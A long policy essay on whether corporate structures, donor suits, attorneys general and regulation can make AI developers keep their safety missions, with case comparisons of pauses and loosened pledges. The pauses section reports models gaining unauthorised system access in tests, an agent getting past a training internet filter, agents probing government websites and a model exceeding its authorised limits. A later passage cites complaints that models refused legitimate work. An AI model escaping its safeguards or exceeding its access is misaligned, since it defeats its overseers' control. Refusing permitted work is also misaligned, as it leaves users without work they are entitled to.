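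Plaintiffs also stand to win little money. Many charters free directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith or disloyalty, and a failure to balance normally counts as neither. Plaintiffs could still ask a judge to block or reverse the decision, but a law firm that works for a share of the damages would have little reason to take the case.

### What the stockholders would have to prove

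The law protects a PBC's directors if their decision was informed, disinterested and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it. In *Drakes Landing*, Delaware's first ruling on PBC directors' duties, the judge treated the last condition as a test for corporate waste, according to Simmerman and colleagues. Waste roughly means giving away the company's assets for almost nothing. A board that releases a profitable model too early is doing nearly the opposite, so this condition is almost useless against directors who care too much about profit.

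It is also hard to show that directors had a personal interest. Under section 365(c), owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest over the balance, unless it would create one in an ordinary corporation. Dario Amodei's stake is worth more than $20 billion, so a 5% fall in the share price would cost him at least $1 billion on paper, but he could still count as disinterested when he voted on a delay.

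The plaintiffs' best chance is therefore to show that the directors did not inform themselves. The plaintiffs might have a case if the safety team had written a warning and the board never asked to see it. They would probably lose if the directors had read the warning, discussed it and released the model anyway.

Most evidence of what the directors knew would be inside the company. Stockholders can ask to inspect corporate records before they sue, but the plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing* did not, and the law firm Akerman notes that the judge repeatedly held this against them.

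The report that a PBC must give its stockholders every two years is less useful. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, then assesses its own success. A developer could set a target for publishing safety research and meet it every time, while cutting its testing of new models.

In *Drakes Landing*, the stockholders of the student lender MPower Financing complained only about the price, so the case did not settle what a stockholder would have to show to win a claim that directors had neglected the mission.

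*Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) advises PBC boards to record in their minutes that they considered the public benefit and the people affected as well as stockholders' financial interests. The advice is sensible, but it also gives a board that cares mainly about profit an easy defence. The directors could discuss the public benefit for 20 minutes, record the discussion and then vote for the release they already wanted.

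### What attorneys general can do

State attorneys general can investigate how a charity uses its assets and sue directors who betray its purpose, which gives them authority over the OpenAI Foundation.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could enforce the promises OpenAI made in 2025 by asking a court to order the company to keep a particular promise, such as giving California 21 days' notice before changing its mission. They could also use charity law against the Foundation's directors. Cozen O'Connor's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* lists the proper use of charitable assets among the protections in California's agreement, and the Foundation's power over the business is arguably one of its most valuable assets.

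If the business released a model that the Foundation's safety committee had ordered it to hold back, the Foundation could replace the directors responsible. It could also sue them, because it owns far more than the 2% of the stock required to do so. If the Foundation did nothing, an attorney general could sue its own directors for failing to protect the mission.

Some of the promises are much easier to enforce than others. Whether OpenAI gave 21 days' notice is simple to check. But its directors also promised not to consider stockholders' financial interests in decisions about safety, and to prove a breach, an attorney general would have to show what they were thinking. That would require an email or minutes in which a director gave revenue as a reason, and careful directors avoid putting that in writing.

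In *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, Frazier (2025) argues that state attorneys general no longer have the resources or the political will to hold large companies to account. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack is good evidence against his claim about political will. Latsonas reports that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, has also said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". Frazier's point about resources is harder to answer, because a state has many charities to supervise and OpenAI can afford as many lawyers as it wants.

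No charity controls Anthropic, so attorneys general don't have this authority over its mission. Section 367 covers "any action" to enforce the balance, which seems to rule out a suit by an attorney general who owns no shares. Attorneys general could still sue Anthropic under ordinary laws, such as those against deceiving consumers.

### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk tried, as a donor, to enforce OpenAI's original mission. He gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, started the rival developer xAI in 2023 and sued in federal court in August 2024. He alleged that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, had turned a charity into a business and enriched themselves.

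Fortune (2026) reported that the case had narrowed to two claims by the time of the trial. The first, breach of charitable trust, alleged that Musk had given money for a specific charitable purpose and OpenAI had used it for something else. The second, unjust enrichment, alleged that the defendants had kept benefits they had no right to. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he wanted the court to order the return of more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the 2025 restructuring.

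OpenAI argued that a donor had no right to bring such a case. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers disagreed in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. The state's supreme court then allowed people with a "special interest" in a trust to sue. In 2005, another court let a donor sue over a medical professorship that the University of California, Los Angeles had not filled as promised.

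Latsonas writes that donors cannot sue over how a charity uses their money, but some can if Judge Gonzalez Rogers is right. Her view is one trial judge's reading of California law, however, and few donors could pay for a case like Musk's.

The evidence in the order is awkward for OpenAI. In September 2017 Musk threatened to stop donating unless the others committed to remaining a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the structure. That November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that if they became a for-profit "b-corp" three months later, "then it was a lie". OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk's gifts came with no such condition, and that he had himself wanted a for-profit company under his control. According to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, two law professors testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit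 arm.

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, so they did not have to decide who was right. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it. The time limits were three years for the charitable trust claim and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk's claims therefore had to rest on harm after August 2021 and August 2022 respectively. But Altman had sent him draft terms for a for-profit company in 2018, and in September 2020 Musk had publicly complained that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

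Musk called this a "calendar technicality". He is right that the verdict did not clear OpenAI, since jurors had to skip the other questions on the verdict form if they found he had sued too late, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. But the time limit is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants to stop a company from drifting from its mission. A company can change in small steps, and the time limit may start to run at an early one. A donor who sues then will have little harm to point to, but waiting until the harm is obvious may leave it too late to sue.

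Attorneys general have more time to enforce a charitable trust, and California's generally has ten years. The trial did not test their agreements with OpenAI either, because Gonzalez Rogers excluded them from evidence.

Musk immediately said he would appeal. His antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft were still open, so on 19 May he asked Gonzalez Rogers for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, which would have let him appeal those without waiting for the rest. A Mondaq article written after 10 August reported that she had not granted one and that he had not filed an appeal. On 26 November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reported only that he had said he would appeal. An appeal by xAI that was in the news over the summer concerns trade secrets, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*.

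### How a company can lawfully drop its mission

Enforcement also depends on the company keeping its mission. In 2019 a Delaware company needed a two-thirds stockholder vote to become a PBC, according to the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019). The current PBC provisions require no special vote to become a PBC or to stop being one. Under the ordinary rules, the board proposes a change to the charter and a majority of the voting shares must approve it, unless the charter requires a larger vote.

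Four of Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, so they could supply that majority unless the charter sets a higher threshold. But the board would have to propose the change first, so the directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust could block it if they held a majority of seats. At OpenAI, the Foundation could refuse to approve such a change.

xAI gave up its mission much more easily. When it joined the lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2024, it called itself a benefit corporation, although it had quietly dropped that status six months earlier, according to the Future of Life Institute. It was therefore accusing OpenAI of abandoning a public mission after giving up its own.

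Anthropic would find it harder to do the same thing quietly. Delaware PBCs must state their status in every notice of a stockholder meeting, and American listed companies must disclose changes to their charters. Stockholders would therefore learn that the mission was gone, but disclosure would not give them a way to restore it.

A company can also leave its mission in place and move the business to another entity. Delaware does not allow a nonprofit to merge with a PBC, but OpenAI did not need a merger to do this. In 2019 it moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into its new for-profit company. The charity kept its purpose and its control, but it no longer employed the people building the technology.

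The easiest way for directors to abandon the mission is to leave the company's governing documents unchanged and favour profit in every trade-off. They would not need a vote or have to notify anyone, and the law would probably protect them if they kept good minutes.

### Rules that apply to every developer

All this supports the view that binding limits have to come from outside the company. A law applies to Meta and xAI as well as to companies with a mission, and directors can't remove it by amending the charter. A developer that spends two months on testing also loses less if the law requires its rivals to do the same.

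Frazier proposes a federal charter for frontier developers, so that a single national authority would approve their corporate structures and Congress could pay for proper supervision. That would address his complaint about the states' resources, but enforcing the mission would still require proving that directors had neglected it, which is difficult.

Several governments have instead imposed specific duties on large developers, whatever their legal form. The table compares three of these laws with the accord that six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed at the White House on 29 September 2026.

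| Rules | Main duties | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
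| White House accord | Set up internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | None |

An Illinois law requires audits, a useful addition because regulators under the California and New York laws rely heavily on what developers report about themselves.

These duties are much easier to enforce than a mission. To show that a developer in California broke the law by not reporting an incident, the attorney general does not have to prove what its directors were thinking or how they weighed profit against safety. California's law also makes some voluntary promises binding, since a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a fine. But the developer writes that framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes and explains the change.

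The White House accord resembles the voluntary policies that companies already had. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and nobody can sue a company for breaking it. An external auditor that was free to publish its findings might still embarrass a company that ignored them.

The fines are small for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue from January to September 2026 was $33.2 billion, so a fine of 3% of that would be just under $1 billion, or about eight days' revenue. The actual limit is based on the previous full year's revenue, so it would be lower for a company growing this fast. Holding back a model for two months could cost Anthropic about $2.8 billion, so a company that cared only about money would rather pay the fine. California's maximum fine is $1 million, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

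The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which is a stronger power than the fine. If a large share of the developer's customers were in Europe, losing that market for several months would cost far more than 3% of a year's revenue. Regulators may be reluctant to go that far, since it would also hurt European businesses that had built products on the model.

### Objections to relying on regulation

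Developers help shape the rules that are supposed to restrain them. TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU AI Act while publicly calling for regulation. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed. Anthropic asked for changes to that bill and later endorsed SB 53, the milder law that California adopted. Brockman has helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York politician who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic has given $20 million to an opposing group that supports AI safety rules.

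Profit pressure can therefore affect the law as well as the company. This can happen even at OpenAI, because its special rule for safety decisions may not cover lobbying. But companies disagree about which laws they want, which gives legislators some freedom to act. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. Such rules could be stricter than the states' laws, or they could replace those laws with weaker ones.

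Most of these rules also apply to developers rather than to the people who use their models. They could require a company to test whether its model helps people build weapons, but they would do little about a customer who uses it to write scam letters to pensioners. Laws against fraud and hacking already cover that customer, but police can enforce them only if they find the offender. The EU AI Act also places duties on organisations that use AI for high-risk purposes such as hiring, but the National Law Review reports that the EU has postponed those duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

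Governments are also customers, and may not want to limit their own use of AI. The administration behind the White House accord punished Anthropic for keeping two restrictions in a military contract. The EU AI Act, the strictest of these laws, does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would leave a similar dispute to the company and its customer.

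## What companies have done when caution cost money

While the laws on AI developers remain weak, a lot depends on what companies do when caution costs them money. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test of Anthropic's structure to come when serving the public becomes costly, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. Besides Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, four companies have made decisions since 2025 in which safety or ethics seemed to conflict with revenue.

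| Date | Company and legal form | Decision | Likely cost of caution | Who decided, and any known role for mission guardians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Google, ordinary for-profit | Dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons | Military contracts | Executives; Google has no mission guardians |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, company managed by a nonprofit | Allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival did without them | Customers lost to that rival | Not disclosed |
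| February 2026 | Anthropic, PBC | Dropped its unconditional pledge to pause | Its place at the frontier, if it paused alone | The board, probably after consulting the trustees |
| February to June 2026 | Anthropic, PBC | Kept its Mythos model from the public | Part of a lead of several months | Management; the trustees reportedly encouraged it |
| August 2026 | Anthropic, PBC | Paused some training and hacking tests | Several weeks of that work | Not disclosed |
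| August 2026 | OpenAI, PBC | Paused some training | At least two weeks of that work | Not disclosed |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, PBC | Paused more work and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | An October product launch | Not disclosed |
| Disclosed in September 2026 | Meta, ordinary for-profit | Delayed a Muse model | Unknown | Not disclosed; Meta has no mission guardians |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, PBC | Delayed training its next model | At least six weeks | Announced by Dario Amodei; no known role for the trustees |

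### Holding back Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that was very good at finding security flaws, and called it too dangerous to release to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool. According to EM360Tech, these organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic said it needed stronger safeguards before a wider release, and it first sold a model of this class to the public on 9 June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

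Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Such a delay could be expensive because models lose their commercial value quickly. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter, so a model held back for four months may miss much of its most profitable period. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 145% in the second quarter of 2026, when Mythos was off the public market for most of the time, but few companies can grow that fast while holding back their best product.

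The *Financial Times* reports that Anthropic's trustees encouraged the limited release of Mythos. This is the best public evidence that the trust has influenced an expensive decision, but it does not show that the trustees changed anyone's mind, since Anthropic's executives may have wanted to limit the release anyway.

They also had commercial reasons to do so. One expert told Fortune (2026) that the approach "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world", who decide which suppliers a large company can trust. Richard Whaling of Charlemagne Labs, a cybersecurity startup, shared Anthropic's worry about misuse but suspected the company had other motives too. A shortage of chips is a plausible motive, since Anthropic was paying high prices for extra computing power by the summer.

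Anthropic held Mythos back, but according to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group still reached it on the day of the announcement through a contractor's access to an outside supplier's systems. Anthropic also expected other developers to have similar models within six to 12 months, so holding Mythos back could delay wide access to these abilities but not prevent it.

### Pauses after accidents

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking hacking tests that Anthropic had set up incorrectly, and a malicious software package from one of the tests ran on 15 systems, according to the Anadolu Agency. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had stopped outside hacking tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at practice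 tasks, which can teach it to break rules if doing so earns the reward.

OpenAI was responding to a more serious accident, the attack on Hugging Face. On 18 August it said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced a pause in other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its new safeguards.

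On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Shelving a flagship product weeks before launch is a sacrifice. But a model like this is also hard to sell, because a bank that asks an agent to check its accounts does not want it to explore other companies' systems. OpenAI could also still sell GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun releasing only that month.

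It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's mission guardians had any part in shelving the model. According to Stokel-Walker, an internal group assesses each model's risks, and Sam Altman or someone he designates then decides whether it is safe to release. The nonprofit's safety committee can stop a release, but Altman may have shelved the model before the committee needed to act. It is less clear who has the final say at Anthropic, because law scholar Kevin Frazier found no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring such decisions to go to the board.

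Meta has no such committee outside its business, yet it delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Mark Zuckerberg mentioned the delay on 15 September and implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. He holds that a company can fix its own problems without waiting for its rivals. Meta has not published enough about the delay for outsiders to judge what it cost.

### Pledges that companies loosened

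In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed both promises in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited a global competition for AI leadership and said that companies and democratic governments should work together to support national security.

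The sceptical Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* compares Anthropic's stated purpose with Google's early motto, "Don't be evil". Within seven years of Google's listing, American regulators had accused the company of deceiving users about their privacy. Outside investors could not have forced this change on Google, because the founders control its parent company. Secure control allows founders to keep a promise that investors dislike, but does not ensure that they will.

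Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company needs before it trains or releases more powerful models. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if it could not provide those safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, dated 24 February 2026, removed that promise. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic will instead publish safety goals and grade its own progress.

According to the newsletter Memorandum, the new policy still allows for a pause, but only if Anthropic leads at the frontier and there is a material risk of catastrophe. If Anthropic were in second place, it would therefore have no commitment to pause, however dangerous its model seemed.

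Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that if Anthropic alone paused, less careful developers would take the lead and the world would be no safer. Memorandum finds this logical but notes that everyone in an arms race can make the same argument. The cost of a pause had also risen. Anthropic was worth around $4 billion when it made the promise and $965 billion by May 2026, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*.

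The trustees who guard Anthropic's mission do not seem to have objected to the change. They presumably knew about it, because earlier versions of the policy required the board to consult the trust before approving changes. The new version took effect on the day Pete Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum over military use. Anthropic therefore gave up a broad promise because of its rivals in the same week that it kept its two narrow limits despite a threat from its customer.

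OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework to allow itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. It promised to announce any relaxation, and to go ahead only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. A year earlier, after Jan Leike resigned and complained that OpenAI put products before safety, Altman had acknowledged that the company had "a lot more to do", TIME reported.

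In September 2026, Anthropic said its updated models would interrupt 85% fewer medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer hacking-related requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Customers had complained that the earlier models refused legitimate work. The percentages alone don't show whether the new safeguards make fewer mistakes, which would leave nobody less safe, or tolerate more risk, which would mean Anthropic weakened them shortly before its listing.

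### What the comparison can show

A company's legal form does not predict these decisions well. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a body charged with protecting the company's mission, and each has held back models and loosened a pledge. Meta and Google have no such body, yet Meta held back a model and Google dropped a pledge.

Counting these cases would not help much because they are not a fair sample. Companies that make more promises have more to break, while a developer that never offered to pause has no such offer to withdraw. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish more about their safety decisions than most companies do, so it is easier to find cases where they held back and cases where they backed down.

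Companies may also be cautious for reasons unrelated to their mission. OpenAI's pauses followed an attack that exposed it to lawsuits, including California's. Meta had a recent reminder that harming the public can be expensive. In August it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times.

Regulators and governments can also apply pressure. Fortune (2026) reported that the US government had flagged Anthropic's new models as dangerous within a week of their public release in June. Anthropic replied that the flaws at issue were minor and that rivals' models could find them too. Dozens of security executives signed a letter supporting that view. A developer that expects this sort of dispute has a selfish reason to test its next model more thoroughly.

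Staff can also push for caution, although the usual worry is that employees with valuable stock will oppose any delay. Just before Amodei called for a slowdown in September, an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that developers were "gambling with our lives". Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) also reports that one of his colleagues put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%.

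Timing helps to separate these explanations. A company that pauses after a public accident may only be limiting the damage to itself. Anthropic restricted Mythos before the model had caused any known disaster, so its decision is better evidence of concern for the public than either company's pauses in August. But the restriction also appealed to corporate customers, which weakens that evidence.

The most informative decisions may never become public. Zico Kolter's testimony about the delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested came out only because Elon Musk sued the company. Other boards may have quietly stopped a release, or ignored their researchers' warnings and released the model anyway. Showing that a company's structure made the difference would require a documented case in which executives wanted to release a model and an oversight body stopped them. Kolter's testimony comes closest,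 but the executives did not resist his committee's requests, so they may have agreed with them.

### What Anthropic will do alone

Since June 2026 Anthropic has called for a much larger slowdown than any it has carried out. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic supported a pause that month if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agreed to stop under the same conditions. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said he did not think Anthropic's statement was a genuine call to slow down.

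On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made a more detailed proposal. He had two new worries: AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack suggested what a more capable group of agents might do. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety rules.
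2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first of Amodei's three steps, which concerned evaluators. Amodei said the second step would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Competitors that agree to delay their products may break antitrust law, even if their purpose is safety. On the third step, he insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

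Altman promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk endorsed the essay but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

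Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October prospectus as taking the same position, that the company would accept evaluators but would not slow down alone. Yet Anthropic also disclosed there that it had recently delayed training a new base model "for more than a month" to protect it from theft. The two are compatible if Anthropic will accept a short delay for a particular purpose but not one long enough to lose its place at the frontier.

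On 30 November, Amodei gave more details in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. The company had moved the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

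Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Smaller research projects continue, making up for some of the lost time. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company has fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses.

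Under another new rule, Anthropic must wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Safety research is exempt. The rule probably slows Anthropic only slightly. If a new model sped up research by 20% compared with its predecessor, Anthropic would lose about three days of progress by waiting 14 days, because researchers could still use the older model. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. With a 90-day wait, Anthropic would lose about 18 days of progress, which it would accept if its rivals had to wait too.

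### Why so much depends on rivals

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead and stopped alone for six weeks, it would lose almost half of that lead. If it stopped alone for a year, it would go from three months ahead to nine months behind. Most of its revenue comes from models less than six months old, so many customers would probably leave. But if every developer stopped for a year, Anthropic would keep its three-month lead.

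This explains why Anthropic takes cheap precautions alone and makes expensive ones conditional. Not all of its rivals have slowed down either. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account, counts four frontier models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. On 30 November, OpenAI published its own statement, saying it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. It asked other developers to promise the same, but according to Tech Trenches it gave no threshold, timeline or means of enforcement.

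Competition is a much weaker reason to refuse a short delay than a long one, as Anthropic's six-week delay shows. A company that makes a conditional promise gives up nothing if the condition is never met, but the promise is still useful if it makes an agreement easier to reach, particularly if outsiders can check who is keeping the agreement.

Outsiders can currently check very little about the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can confirm when pretraining starts. The disclosure in the prospectus is some evidence that the delay was real, because a false statement there would carry legal risk. But Anthropic still released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its listing. Investors do not seem to have been alarmed by the cost of the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day Amodei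 announced it, though perhaps partly because index funds had to buy them.

Embedded evaluators are supposed to make such claims easier to verify. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, mostly because Anthropic used AI in its own research. However, Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have not given evaluators the full access they promised because they want to protect their trade secrets.

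Critics object that Anthropic has too much at stake to decide how fast the industry should go. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, about the dangers of a commercial race but notes that Anthropic is winning it. A general slowdown could preserve that lead, and Anthropic could afford to comply with new rules more easily than a smaller company trying to catch up. This conflict of interest is a good reason to let someone else write the rules, but it does not show that a slowdown would be a mistake.

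Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". His November essay calls for a law with five parts:

- Developers would assess a frontier model's risks before they train it or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
- A government agency or licensed outsiders would test models and audit developers.
- Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators.
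- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Safety standards would rise with a model's abilities, and the authorities could stop a developer from training or releasing a model that fell short.

Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had been promoting a weaker proposal in Congress weeks earlier. Under a draft bill that leaked in October, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and it would have to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, though Anthropic soon said it would revise that part. If Congress passed the version in the essay instead, Anthropic's American rivals would have to wait too, and Anthropic would lose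 much less of its lead during a long delay.
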